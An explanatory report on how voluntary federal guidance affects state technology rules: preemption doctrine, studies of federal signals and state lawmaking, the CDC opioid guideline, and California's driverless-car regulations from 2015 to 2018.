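# How Voluntary Federal Guidance Changes State Technology Rules

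## Nonbinding federal documents and the states' power to regulate

In the United States, a new technology usually comes under both federal and state law. The states hold the police power, a general authority to govern for public health, safety and welfare. The federal government has no such general authority and may act only where the Constitution gives it power, though this covers a great deal, including trade between states. A state therefore does not need federal permission to regulate driverless cars or chatbots, and can do so unless a federal law prevents it.

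Federal agencies and the White House also publish guidance, meaning documents that recommend how companies or states should treat a technology but create no legal duty. Some states have nonetheless loosened their rules after federal guidance appeared, and others have turned federal advice into binding law. It is hard to establish whether the guidance caused either result, and the answer depends partly on what legal effect each kind of document can have.

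### How federal law displaces state law

The Supremacy Clause of the Constitution makes "the Laws of the United States" supreme over contrary state law. Lawyers call this displacement of state law preemption. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023), a primer for members of Congress, covers the main kinds of preemption and the leading cases.

Express preemption happens when the text of a federal statute bars states from regulating a certain matter. The federal pesticide statute, for example, forbids states to impose labeling requirements that add to the federal ones or differ from them. In *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026), seven of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that this clause blocks state lawsuits over the lack of a cancer warning on the weedkiller Roundup. Hjelmaas explains in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer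 Warnings* that they did so because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had registered the product and approved its label without such a warning.

Conflict preemption does not require an express preemption clause. It arises when a company cannot obey both federal and state law. In the Supreme Court's example, if a federal law banned the sale of avocados with more than 7 percent oil and a state banned those with less than 8 percent, nobody could lawfully sell an avocado in that state. Conflict preemption also arises when a company could obey both laws but the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. Justice Thomas would abandon this second branch, and Justice Gorsuch has joined him, though theirs was still a minority view in 2023.

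Field preemption, the broadest kind, applies when Congress has taken over a whole subject, so even a state law that repeats the federal rule is invalid. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona provision that made it a state crime for noncitizens not to carry the registration papers federal law requires, because registration was entirely a federal matter. *Advisory Nonpreemption* (Light 2017), a law review article about driverless cars, gives aviation safety as another example. Courts do not readily infer that Congress has taken over a field, and a long, detailed set of federal rules is not enough by itself.

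A state's power to regulate also depends on whether a federal standard is a floor (a minimum that states may exceed) or a ceiling (a maximum that they may not). The Clean Air Act sets a floor for tailpipe limits, and with a waiver from the EPA, California may set its own if they protect health at least as well as the federal ones. The classic example of a ceiling is *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), in which the Supreme Court held that people could not use state damages suits to make airbags compulsory in effect. The Department of Transportation had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of passive restraint, partly to hold down costs and partly to let buyers get used to airbags. In 2011 the Court held that a federal rule letting carmakers choose between two types of rear seatbelt did not block a state claim, because preserving that choice had not been an important federal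 aim. A rule that looks like a floor can therefore be a ceiling, depending on why the agency wrote it.

### Why advice does not bind a state

Preemption always starts from a law, and an agency can make law only with power Congress has given it. In *Merck Sharp & Dohme Corp. v. Albrecht*, a 2019 case about a drug label, the U.S. Supreme Court repeated the long-standing principle that without such a grant an agency "literally has no power to act, let alone pre-empt" state legislation. An agency with that power normally uses it through notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which it publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and issues a final rule. A regulation made this way can displace state law much as a statute can.

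The justices in *Albrecht* also mentioned formal rejections of a label and other agency action "carrying the force of law", but left open exactly which methods would suffice. According to SCOTUSblog's summary, Justice Thomas went further in his separate opinion, reasoning that a letter from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that lacked the force of law could not count as "Law" under the Supremacy Clause.

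A lawsuit over canned tuna provided a more direct test. Deborah Fellner sued Tri-Union Seafoods under state law, claiming that the company had not adequately warned her about mercury in its fish. The FDA had published a consumer advisory on mercury in 2004 and had written to California's attorney general about a similar state suit against tuna companies. A federal trial judge relied on that letter in dismissing Fellner's claim, but the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, revived it in August 2008. JURIST's *Third Circuit rules FDA regulations do not bar state claim* (2008) quotes the court's finding that neither the advisory nor the letter "constitutes a federal legal standard or binding regulatory action". Public Citizen, which argued Fellner's side, reports in *Fellner v. Tri-Union Seafoods, LLC* that the Supreme Court declined to hear the company's appeal.

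In the tuna and weedkiller cases, the form of the federal agency's decision mattered more than how firmly the agency held its opinion. In both, a company pointed to an agency that had considered a health risk and had not required a warning. In the weedkiller case, the EPA had reached its view in a registration decision under a statute, and the Court held that this decision "constitutes a federal labeling requirement", as quoted in Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Monsanto v. Durnell*. In the tuna case, the FDA had only a letter and an advisory.

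An informal federal document, such as a letter, may still help a company win a ruling in court. In the California tuna suit, a state trial judge ruled in May 2006 that federal law preempted the attorney general's case, according to an account of the Fellner litigation that Public Citizen hosts.

### The documents and their legal force

Agency guidance, in the narrow sense, is an agency's published explanation of how it interprets a law or what conduct it considers best. Agencies issue it without notice and comment. Judges do not have to follow it, but under *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944) they may give it weight according to how persuasive they find it, so it can affect how they decide a close question about a statute's meaning. In a policy statement, an agency announces its general position or how it intends to use its powers. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive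 Order*, notes that a policy statement generally cannot preempt state law on its own, but that litigants can cite it and officials can build later rules on it.

A model state policy is a draft that a federal agency offers to state legislatures and regulators. It has no force until a state adopts it, after which it binds as that state's own law. A technical framework is a set of methods for managing some risk. One example is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Companies may use or ignore such a framework unless a state statute or a contract refers to it.

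An executive order is a president's written instruction to the executive branch, and it binds the officials who receive it. *An Introduction to Federal Preemption* (Better Balance, 2017) explains the distinction lawyers sometimes draw between orders that rest on a statute and orders that rest only on the president's own constitutional powers. Either kind must be legally valid before it can displace state law. An order addressed to agencies, such as Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 on state AI laws, does not preempt state law, though officials may later take steps that do. A legislative recommendation has the least legal force, since it is a proposal that has no effect unless Congress enacts it, which Congress usually does not do.

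### Advice alone and advice with a threat behind it

A federal recommendation without legal force can still put practical pressure on states. An agency may only make a recommendation, or federal officials may attach a consequence, either a lawsuit against states that keep a law the officials dislike or the loss of federal money. Legal scholars have studied how agencies put similar pressure on companies. Light recounts that Lars Noah calls this "administrative arm-twisting," in which an agency threatens a penalty, or threatens to withhold a benefit, to get "voluntary" compliance with a request that it could not impose directly. A grant condition aimed at a state legislature works in much the same way.

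To sue a state on preemption grounds, the Justice Department needs to point to a binding federal law. Without one, it can turn to the dormant commerce clause, a doctrine under which the Constitution limits state interference with interstate trade even where Congress has passed no law. Under *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), state laws generally survive this challenge unless they deliberately favor local businesses over outsiders. Under a 1970 test, courts can also strike down a law whose burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Bullock, who writes for the legal research group LawAI, expects the best-known state AI laws to survive both tests. Even a state that expects to win must pay for its defense and wait for a ruling.

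Federal funding probably puts more pressure on states than nonbinding documents do. The federal government gives state and local governments about a trillion dollars a year, more than a quarter of it in discretionary grants, where agencies have some choice about recipients and amounts. In 2025 the Department of Transportation tried to make all its grants conditional on help with immigration enforcement. States sued, and in November a federal court in Rhode Island ruled the conditions unlawful, partly because Congress had never authorized them. That ruling could still be overturned on appeal, and other grant programs give states weaker grounds to sue. More importantly, a state can give in even when the law is on its side. Bullock argues that the prospect of waiting years for a grant could deter some legislatures from passing a bill, whatever the courts eventually decided.

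The pressure also falls unevenly. During Congress's 2025 fight over a pause on state AI laws, Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry pointed out that smaller conservative states with large rural populations need federal broadband money, while California and New York can afford to do without it. A state that backs down under the threat of losing federal money may do so more because it needs the money than because it agrees with the federal advice.

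Guidance that carries consequences is not always easy to distinguish from guidance that doesn't. An agency that reminds states it could later override them has attached a consequence of sorts to its advice. But a rule the agency might write someday is a much weaker threat than a lawsuit or the loss of money the state has already budgeted.

### Judging whether a rule became weaker, and why

A rule is weaker only in comparison with an earlier version, either the law it replaced or the bill as first proposed. The later version is weaker if it imposes fewer duties, covers fewer companies, products or uses, or has lighter enforcement. Lighter enforcement could mean smaller fines, a chance to fix a violation before any penalty, or no right for individuals to sue. Duties, coverage and enforcement can change in opposite directions. A legislature might drop a duty to audit but double the fine for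 breaking the remaining duties, and in that case it is better to report each change than to give a single verdict.

Light observes that some rules cannot be ranked on a single scale of strictness. Nevada required an autonomous car to carry a human who could take control, while Michigan treated the driving software as the legal driver. Michigan's law imposes one fewer duty, but whether it is less safe depends on how well the software drives.

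When a state changes a rule after federal guidance appears, the guidance did not necessarily cause the change. In 2012, Florida required the operator of an autonomous vehicle to be physically inside it. In 2013, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for car safety, published a preliminary policy on such vehicles that urged states to keep a licensed driver in the driver's seat, ready to take over. Florida's legislature deleted its requirement in 2016, the opposite of what NHTSA had recommended.

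Changes in the technology are a more likely explanation for the differences between the 2012 and 2016 laws. In 2013 NHTSA knew of no prototype that could use public roads without a driver ready to take over, and by late 2015 Google was asking the agency whether its software could count as the driver. Federal influence is still possible, because NHTSA announced in January 2016 that it would write guidance for fully automated cars. Comparing the two laws cannot distinguish between these explanations or rule out others, such as lobbying, a new governor, a rival state's friendlier rules, or a company's warning that it will leave.

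States can also influence federal documents. NHTSA consulted states before it published its next policy in September 2016, so a state rule and a federal document may agree because state officials helped to shape the document. Better evidence of federal influence includes an amendment that follows the federal document within days, wording copied from it, or lawmakers who give it as their reason. Comparison with similar states that did not face the same threat also helps. Influence is hardest to detect when it keeps a legislator from filing a bill, because that leaves almost no evidence.

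### Advisory nonpreemption

Light argues that one form of federal advice can give states room to regulate, although most concerns about such advice involve pressure on the states. In this practice, which Light calls advisory nonpreemption, an agency publicly tells states whether it believes it has the power to regulate a new technology and what would happen to their rules if it used that power, but it does not yet displace those rules. The agency makes this statement in guidance, before proposing a rule, and must reconsider after a set time.

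Light's example is NHTSA's policy of September 2016. For fifty years the federal government had regulated vehicles and the states had regulated drivers, and software that drives a car is arguably both vehicle and driver. NHTSA treated it as vehicle equipment and so a federal matter. The vehicle safety statute, however, displaces state performance standards only when a federal standard on the same aspect of performance "is in effect", and NHTSA had issued none for driverless cars. (A federal court had reasoned similarly in 2015 that Vermont's labeling requirement for genetically engineered food could not differ from a federal requirement that did not exist.) NHTSA could therefore only advise the states. It wrote that it "strongly encourages" them to leave the performance of these vehicles to the Department of Transportation. It asked any state that regulated performance anyway to consult it,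 and it promised to revisit the policy within a year.

Light prefers guidance to silence, which would leave states just as free to regulate, because guidance is more transparent. States and companies learn what the agency is thinking while they can still change its mind. The time limit matters because nobody yet knows who the best regulator is. If the cars cannot handle snow, they might work in Nevada but fail in Maine, and local rules would make sense. But if they constantly cross state lines, fifty sets of rules could themselves cause crashes. Light adds that a binding rule made too early can do damage. If NHTSA's 2013 advice about a human driver had been mandatory, it would likely have stifled Google's design for a car with no steering wheel.

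Light concedes that nonbinding guidance has drawbacks. Companies face differing rules in the meantime. The public gets no guaranteed chance to comment and little chance of review in court. Temporary advice can also become outdated. The FDA, for example, relied on an informal policy on computerized medical devices for about twenty-five years. Light replies that states remain free to act under nonbinding guidance, and that a state that does so forces the federal agency to respond.

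That reply assumes that states will feel free to regulate. Light firmly maintains that advisory nonpreemption is not a threat, because it opens a conversation and takes no power from anyone. But when an agency claims authority over a subject and asks states to leave it to the agency, a legislature may reasonably decide not to spend a session on rules that could be void within a year or two. Light's argument is about what agencies should do, and in 2017 it was too early to know how states would react. Light wrote that it "remains to be seen" whether they would keep writing their own rules or drift toward uniform ones.

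## What studies show about federal signals and state lawmaking

When Light wrote in 2017, political scientists had spent years studying how states respond to federal activity, mostly in areas such as smoking, abortion and criminal justice. They call the spread of a policy idea from the federal government to the states top-down diffusion. Most of their studies cover federal laws that come with money or a mandate. A smaller group looks at signaling, in which federal activity influences states through what it reveals about future federal action, expert opinion or political support.

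### How advice can change a legislator's vote

State legislators have more possible subjects than they have time to handle. McCann, Shipan and Volden (2015), in *Top-Down Federalism*, argue that federal attention to a problem helps them choose, because it suggests that the issue is prominent and that some voters want action. Federal attention could also have the opposite effect, since lawmakers who expect Congress to deal with a difficult subject may gladly leave it alone, a response that McCann and colleagues call deference.

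Guidance can encourage deference by raising the expected chance of preemption, as NHTSA's 2016 claim to authority over driverless-car software might have done.

Guidance also gives states free expertise and text. A technical statute needs definitions and a workable list of duties, which a legislature with few staff may struggle to write. A model policy makes it easier to pass a law, which may be stricter or weaker than the one the state would have written itself.

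Opponents of a bill can quote a federal document as proof that experts consider binding rules premature, and supporters can quote federal material too. McCann and colleagues expect advocacy groups to follow debates in Washington and pass useful points on to state legislators.

A White House document shows state politicians what their party's leaders want. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *The Trump Administration and Top-Down Federalism* cites Alan Greenblatt's observation that many Republican states are imitating Trump administration policies. Politicians in the other party may treat the same document as a reason to do the opposite.

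### A worked example

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a legislature is choosing between a strict law and a weak one. The strict law is worth 100 to the state if it survives, but the state loses 30 in legal fees and wasted effort if federal law displaces it. The weak law is worth a safe 40, because nobody expects a challenge.

At first, legislators put the chance of displacement at 0.2. The strict law's expected value is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 30 = 74, and they prefer it to the weak law. A federal agency then publishes a policy statement claiming authority over the subject, and legislators raise their estimate to 0.5. The strict law's expected value falls to 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 30 = 35, so the state switches to the weak law.

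The state switches once the estimated chance passes about 0.46. If the statement had raised it only to 0.4, the strict law would still have been worth 48, and the state would have kept it. A federal document can therefore worry legislators without changing any law, but a state close to the threshold may switch after a small rise in its estimate. States that care more about the strict law, or can more easily afford a lawsuit, will keep it at higher estimated chances.

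A second legislature lacks the votes for a strict law. The weak law is again worth 40, but drafting it would cost 50, so without federal guidance the legislature passes nothing. A free federal template cuts the drafting cost to 10, and the legislature passes the weak law for a net gain of 30.

The same template could weaken the law in the first state, even if nobody there fears preemption. With the chance of displacement still at 0.2 and a drafting cost of 50, the strict law is worth 24 after costs. If the template fits only the weak law, that law is worth 30, so the state chooses it.

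Real legislatures do not make these calculations, and members of the same legislature may want different things. But the example shows why theory alone cannot predict the direction of the effect, which depends on how much a document changes legislators' expectations and on what they would have done without it.

### Smoking laws and attention from Congress

McCann and colleagues tested their argument on state laws restricting indoor smoking between 1975 and 2000. Congress often debated smoking in those years but passed few laws that set requirements for states. Forty states restricted smoking in government buildings during the period, and thirty-two restricted it in restaurants.

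To measure federal attention, the researchers counted 98 days of congressional hearings and 403 bills on tobacco and health, and combined them into a yearly score. They used event history analysis, which follows each state year by year until it passes its first law and estimates what raises or lowers the odds of passage. They compared state laws with the previous year's activity in Congress and adjusted for other influences, such as tobacco production, neighboring states' laws and how liberal the state government was.

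On average, activity in Congress had no detectable effect on state laws the following year, but the response varied with how professional a state's legislature was. In states with highly professional legislatures, those with long sessions, good salaries and large staffs, a one-point rise in the score went with about 50 percent higher odds of passing a restriction. One extra four-day hearing had an effect of that size. In states with the least professional legislatures, such as New Hampshire and the Dakotas, a one-point rise went with about 30 percent lower odds of passing a restaurant law. It had no clear effect on their laws for government buildings, which were less controversial.

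These percentages apply to a small yearly chance. In an average year, about 6 percent of the states without a government-building law passed one, and 50 percent higher odds would raise that to roughly 8 percent.

Health lobbyists also seemed to strengthen the response, though the evidence for this was statistically significant only for restaurant laws. In states where about a fifth of lobbyists worked for health organizations, a one-point rise was associated with roughly 40 percent higher odds of a law covering government buildings and 30 percent higher odds of one covering restaurants.

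The main rival explanation is that Congress and the states were reacting to the same events. States were more likely to pass smoking laws in years when Congress was also active on the issue. Using the previous year's congressional activity reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since Congress might have responded sooner to the same public concern. McCann and colleagues acknowledge this and call for more research.

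It is also uncertain how far the results apply to guidance. A congressional hearing or bill suggests that a binding federal law may be coming, while an agency often publishes guidance because it has decided not to write a rule yet. The researchers added the Surgeon General's reports on smoking, which are purely advisory, to their models, and their findings about Congress barely changed. That does not show whether the reports influenced states.

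The study recorded only the date of each state's first law, so it treated a law requiring restaurants to set aside a smoking section the same as a total ban. This is the more serious limit on what it can show about weaker rules. The 30 percent drop is decent evidence that some legislatures hold back when Congress takes an interest, but it does not show that any state weakened a rule.

### Clear signals, money and party

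The strength of a federal signal seems to matter. In *Making the National Local* (2004), Allen, Pettus and Haider-Markel used event history analysis to study laws across the 50 states covering hate crimes, what opponents call partial-birth abortion, and truth in sentencing, which requires prisoners to serve most of their sentences. They found that states were influenced by federal money and by "strong, clear signals" about what the federal government wanted and might do next. They concluded that weak or ambiguous signals may still have an indirect influence. The finding about possible future action fits the idea that legislators respond to the risk of preemption, though the study examined the spread of new laws, not their strictness.

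Federal signals can also affect what legislators propose. Karch (2012), in *Vertical Diffusion and the Policy-Making Process*, examined state legislation on embryonic stem cell research from 1999 to 2008 and linked the pattern of bill introductions to President George W. Bush's televised address on the subject. McCann and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that a presidential veto can prompt states to act. Counts of enacted laws may miss influence that counts of bills would pick up, and McCann and colleagues suspect this led them to underestimate the federal effect.

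Federal grants and mandates probably lead states to adopt policies much faster than encouragement alone does. In *Punctuated Equilibrium Theory and the Diffusion of Innovations*, Boushey (2012) fitted curves to the spread of 81 state policies, using a model that separates imitation of other states from outside pressure on all states at once. For the average policy, outside pressure led about 2 percent of the states that had not yet adopted it to do so each year. For three policies that the federal government had backed with major grants or mandates, the figure was 24 percent. One was a motorcycle helmet requirement, which federal officials had tied to highway funding.

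Boushey warns that three policies are a very small sample. The comparison is also weak evidence about the effect of advice alone, because Boushey counted only major grants and mandates as federal intervention. Some of the other 78 policies may have been backed by federal recommendations, while others may have had no federal involvement. Policies can also spread quickly without a mandate. Nearly every state adopted the Amber Alert, a public warning about an abducted child, between 1999 and 2006. Based on a model, Boushey attributes this to states copying one another.

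Even generous federal funding sometimes fails to persuade states to adopt a policy. Under the Affordable Care Act of 2010, the federal government offered to pay the full cost of covering people newly eligible for Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, through 2016 and 90 percent later. *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (DellaVigna and Kim, 2025) shows that states divided along party lines over whether to expand coverage, even though Republican-voting states had a larger share of residents who stood to benefit. When the original Medicaid program began in 1966, with a somewhat less generous federal contribution, 37 states joined within two years, and a state's voting pattern did not predict when it joined.

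DellaVigna and Kim found a similar shift across 602 state policies adopted from the 1950s to the 2010s. For each policy, they estimated how much a state's odds of adopting it rose when similar states already had, measuring similarity by location, presidential vote and party control of the state government, among other measures. Location was the best predictor before 2000, and party control was the best in the 2010s. In that decade, heavy adoption among states run by the same party raised a state's odds by about 90 percent (a coefficient of 0.64), compared with about 50 percent (0.42) for heavy adoption among nearby states. The party-control effect applied only where one party held the governorship and both legislative chambers.

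When several states run by the president's party change their rules soon after a White House document appears, it is hard to tell whether the document influenced them. They may be following it, copying each other or acting on views they already shared. DellaVigna and Kim describe most of their findings as patterns rather than proof of cause. They come closer to a causal test by looking at states that moved from divided government to full control by one party. Since 2000, such states have become more likely to pass laws aligned with that party, but no more likely to pass bipartisan ones.

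Partisanship can also push a state away from federal policy. In the doctoral dissertation *A Collection of Red States and Blue States*, Miras found that legislators introduce more bills in states run by the party that is out of power nationally, especially on subjects its core voters care about. Only Democratic-controlled states turned the extra bills into more laws. Federal guidance from a Republican administration might therefore restrain lawmaking in Republican states while provoking more of it in Democratic ones, and the average effect across all states could be near zero.

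The data behind these studies are poorly suited to detecting weaker rules. DellaVigna and Kim's main dataset, for example, records whether a state adopted a policy but not its details, so it would show that a state passed a minimum wage law but not what the wage was. It also leaves out repeals, on the grounds that they are rare. If a state replaced a strict law with a milder one on the same subject, the change might not appear in the data. Case studies that describe the content of each law are more useful here, though harder to generalize from.

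### When states make federal advice stricter

States ignored the federal position on marijuana when deciding whether to pass a law but paid attention to it when writing the details. By 2017, 29 states had legalized medical marijuana although federal law still prohibited it. Hannah and Mallinson (2018), in *Defiant Innovation*, found only mixed evidence that federal signals affected which states legalized it. In a plain-language summary, *Uncooperative federal government has led to innovation on marijuana policy*, they report that liberal and less religious states were more likely to do so, as were states where citizens can put laws on the ballot.

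Under President Obama, the Justice Department issued the Ogden memo, which advised federal prosecutors not to focus on people who were clearly complying with state medical marijuana laws. According to a London School of Economics blog article (LSE, 2020), the memo unintentionally encouraged states to build more robust programs. Patients and suppliers were safer from prosecution if state law defined exactly what they could do, so the nonbinding memo gave states a reason to write more detailed rules.

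The best-documented case is the voluntary guideline on prescribing opioids that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published in March 2016. It contained 12 recommendations, mainly for primary care clinicians treating chronic pain, and did not cover cancer treatment or end-of-life care. For short-term pain, the CDC advised that three days' supply or less would often be enough and that "more than seven days will rarely be needed," as quoted in *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina*.

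Many states turned this advice into fixed limits. Ten states had laws limiting opioid prescriptions for pain in 2016, and 39 had them by the end of 2019, according to the Network for Public Health Law's *Laws Limiting the Prescribing or Dispensing of Opioids* (2021). The limits ranged from 3 to 31 days, and seven days was the most common. Fourteen states also capped the dose. Temple University's Center for Public Health Law Research (2022) counted 33 states with at least one limit of seven days or less.

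The Temple researchers found that 22 states let prescribers exceed the legal limit when their professional judgment called for it. In a state without that exception, a doctor could break the law by writing a ten-day prescription, even though the CDC had only described such prescriptions as rarely necessary.

In 2019, Dowell, Haegerich and Chou, who had helped write the guideline, wrote in *No Shortcuts to Safer Opioid Prescribing* that some policies supposedly based on it were inconsistent with its recommendations and often went beyond them. They criticized hard limits, inflexible use of the dosage and duration thresholds, and sudden cuts to patients' doses. The guideline had advised clinicians to avoid raising a patient's daily dose to the equivalent of 90 milligrams of morphine or more, or to "carefully justify" doing so. Some policymakers and clinicians had used this advice to cut off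 patients who were already taking more, which the paper said was likely to harm those patients.

When the CDC revised the guideline, Dowell, Ragan and colleagues (2022) repeated in *CDC Clinical Practice Guideline for Prescribing Opioids for Pain* that the 2016 document was not intended to lead to new laws and that its recommendations were voluntary and meant to be flexible. They acknowledged that some of the resulting policies might have helped some patients, but they linked misuse of the guideline to untreated pain, withdrawal, overdose and suicidal behavior.

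The guideline probably caused some of these laws, since the number of states with limits nearly quadrupled within four years and the most common limit matched a figure in the CDC's text. But it cannot explain all of them. Deaths from prescription opioids had risen about fourfold between 1999 and 2010, so legislators already had reason to act, and they could also copy other states. According to the FDA, many states also based their rules on other federal material, including a military pain guideline and payment policies from the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid. Because payment policies carry financial consequences, the opioid laws are not a clean test of voluntary advice alone.

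The opioid case also differs from the worked example in a way that helps explain why states made the advice stricter. The CDC does not regulate doctors and had not claimed the subject for itself, so its guideline gave states no new reason to fear preemption. The guideline also gave legislators a number with expert backing, and "seven days" is much easier to write into a statute than a rule that tells a doctor to weigh each patient's circumstances.

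## California's driverless car rules, 2015 to 2026

California was already drafting binding rules on driverless cars when NHTSA published its voluntary guidance. Unlike the CDC, NHTSA regulates the industry it advises, but no federal grant or lawsuit backed the guidance. California's officials had to publish their reasons whenever they changed a formal proposal, so readers can see which changes they attributed to NHTSA and which to something else.

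A 2012 state law, Senate Bill 1298, required the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to write the regulations needed for self-driving vehicles to operate safely. The DMV's testing rules took effect in September 2014 and required a trained test driver behind the wheel. In December 2015, the DMV published its first draft of rules for deployment, its term for use by the public.

California and the federal government both came to classify automated cars using a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body. At Level 3, the car drives itself some of the time, but a human must be ready to take over when prompted. At Level 4, it needs no human driver in certain places or conditions, and at Level 5 it needs none anywhere. The table compares the documents on whether the car needed a driver and how a company had to show that the car was safe.

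| Date | Document | Driver | Showing that the car is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2013 | NHTSA's advice to states | Testing only; if a state allows more, a licensed driver in the driver's seat | No safety letter yet |
| December 2015 | California's first draft | Licensed driver able to take over at once | Company certification plus a test by an outside organization |
| 20 September 2016 | NHTSA's policy, with a model state policy | Not needed at Levels 4 and 5 | Voluntary 15-point safety letter to NHTSA |
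| 30 September 2016 | California's second draft | Needed only at Level 3; no steering wheel needed if federal rules allow | Outside test dropped; company certifies that it follows NHTSA's guidance and gives the state a copy of the letter |
| March 2017 | California's formal proposal | As before | Copy of the letter required for driverless testing and all public use |
| September 2017 | NHTSA's new guidance | Covers cars with no driver | Voluntary self-assessment, which companies may publish; states urged not to codify |
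| October 2017 | California's revision | As before | Letter no longer required; copy due only if the company has already published an assessment |
| February 2018 | California's final rules | As before | Same as October |

### Who has to be in the car

In its *Preliminary Statement of Policy Concerning Automated Vehicles*, published in May 2013, NHTSA explained that several states had asked how to run road tests safely. It advised them not to allow self-driving cars for any purpose except testing. States that did allow other uses should at least require a licensed driver in the driver's seat, according to an account of the statement by the law firm Michigan Auto Law (2013).

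California could not follow the main advice because Senate Bill 1298 required rules for public use. The December 2015 draft followed the fallback advice and added many requirements. According to California DMV's *Summary of Draft Autonomous Vehicles Deployment Regulations* (2015), the driver would need a special certificate from the department, would have to monitor the car at all times, and would be responsible for its traffic violations. The driver would also have to be able to take control immediately, so in practice the car would need a steering wheel. An outside organization would test each vehicle on common driving maneuvers. Companies could lease the cars to the public but not sell them, under a three-year permit that required monthly reports.

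The department left driverless cars out of this draft because it thought companies needed more experience testing them, and it promised to cover them in later rules. So nine months before NHTSA published its model state policy, California already expected to write rules for driverless cars.

NHTSA was also changing its position. Its *Autonomous Vehicles Policy Update 2016* (2016) had promised guidance on fully automated cars, which it released on 20 September as the *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* (2016). This contained performance guidance for companies and a model policy for states, which would require a licensed driver for cars at Level 3 and below but not at Levels 4 and 5.

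Ten days later, the DMV published a second draft with the same dividing line. The department explained in its *Invitation to Pre-Notice Public Discussions on Proposed Regulations* (2016) that federal action had "informed the latest draft". The draft would now allow a car with no steering wheel or brake pedal on the road if it met federal safety standards or if the company could show that NHTSA considered the missing controls permissible.

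Ten days is very little time to rewrite a set of regulations, so the federal policy may not have been what made California give up its driver requirement. The DMV had worked closely with NHTSA and the national association of motor vehicle administrators on the model state policy, so it knew roughly what was coming. Some of the model also resembles California's earlier rules, partly because the state had helped to shape it. NHTSA suggested that companies prove they could pay $5 million in damages, and that they first test their cars under "controlled conditions that simulate" the roads they would use. Both the sum and the phrase appear in the older testing rules, which California DMV's *Modified Express Terms* (2017) reproduces along with later amendments.

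In the *Initial Statement of Reasons* for its March 2017 proposal, the California DMV explained that it proposed allowing cars without drivers because companies had developed systems "capable of operating without the presence of a driver inside the vehicle" since the 2014 testing rules. It had considered banning driverless tests but decided against it because the technology was advancing quickly and such vehicles could help people get around.

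The DMV dropped the outside test for practical reasons. At two workshops, commenters explained how hard it would be to design a test that could assure the public of a vehicle's safety. The DMV concluded that it could not write pass-or-fail criteria for every testing organization to use, so results would vary between testers. Dropping the test also brought California closer to the federal system, in which manufacturers certify their own vehicles. But the DMV did not give that as a reason, and its account of the workshops is specific enough to be believable.

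For these two changes, then, the evidence that voluntary guidance weakened California's rules is thin.

### Turning a voluntary letter into a state requirement

The second draft was stricter than the federal policy in one respect. NHTSA had asked companies to send it a "safety assessment" letter explaining how they had dealt with 15 subjects, including cybersecurity, data recording, the conditions in which the car could drive itself, and how it would reach a safe state if something failed. The letter was voluntary, but California's draft required any company that wanted to test or deploy a self-driving car to give the state a copy and certify that it followed NHTSA's guidance.

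NHTSA had written that the guidance was "not intended for States to codify as legal requirements", but other parts of the same policy suggested ways for states to use it. NHTSA advised any state that insisted on regulating performance to base its rules on the guidance. Its model state policy suggested that a company applying to test cars should state that each vehicle followed the guidance, and gave a copy of the safety assessment letter as an example of suitable evidence. NHTSA also planned to write a federal rule making the letter mandatory. A California official who read the whole document could reasonably have concluded that NHTSA would not object to a state asking for the letter.

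The draft also included requirements that had no federal counterpart. A company needed an ordinance or resolution from local authorities before it could test driverless cars on their roads. Before offering such cars to the public, it had to submit at least one annual report of "disengagements" (occasions when the self-driving system stopped driving) and certify that it had resolved the causes.

### The argument over codifying

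Carmakers objected at a public workshop on 19 October 2016. The Los Angeles Times' *Driverless-car makers worry that California's proposed rules will slow their progress* quotes David Strickland, a former head of NHTSA who spoke for a coalition that Ford, Google and others had founded: "Mandating compliance is completely counter to NHTSA's objective." A representative of the Association of Global Automakers warned that the DMV might reject a company's letter after NHTSA had approved it. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, reported and endorsed that argument in *Self-Driving Car Developers Blast Dangerous Draft California Regulations*.

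The conflict the association described could not formally arise, because NHTSA had no power to approve new vehicles or technologies in advance and so had no approval for California to contradict. NHTSA acknowledged this limit in the same 2016 policy. The claim that California was taking over a federal power was also weaker than it sounded, because NHTSA had no standard for driverless cars that could displace a state's.

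According to CEI, Brian Soublet, the DMV's general counsel, said at the workshop that because NHTSA had issued no standards for automated vehicles, the 2012 state law required the DMV to do work that would normally fall to NHTSA. CEI responded that the DMV had no expertise in vehicle safety, and wanted the legislature to repeal the law's safety provisions or, failing that, Congress to preempt them.

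The R Street Institute (2016), another free-market think tank, made a better argument in written comments that CEI and two other groups joined. It noted that the draft required companies to certify that they tested cars "in accordance with" the federal guidance, but did not explain who would decide whether they had. The duty would be light if the DMV only checked that a letter was in the file. But if the DMV judged the substance, companies would have to comply with guidance that NHTSA had written in general terms and never put through a full rulemaking, and even a company acting in good faith could fall short. R Street suggested deleting the certification, or at least adding that NHTSA's interpretation would control. It also wanted every reference to the letter removed, although it expected NHTSA to make the letter compulsory eventually.

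CEI's reading of the federal policy changed within a month. On the day NHTSA released the policy, CEI's *A Free Market Response to the Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* complained that the agency was calling its guidance voluntary while encouraging states to mandate it. In October, CEI cited the sentence against codifying the guidance as proof that California had misread the policy. The policy contained both passages, but CEI's first reading supports what California did.

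Consumer advocates wanted binding rules but had a low opinion of the letter. At the October workshop, Carmen Balber of Consumer Watchdog, a California advocacy group, said that the 15-point assessment had "no substance" and was unenforceable. In comments on the March 2017 proposal, Consumer Watchdog compared the federal policy to asking carmakers to "please drop a letter in the mail" saying they had thought about the issues. It wanted California to write its own safety standards. A compulsory letter would have made companies describe their safety work without setting a minimum level of safety.

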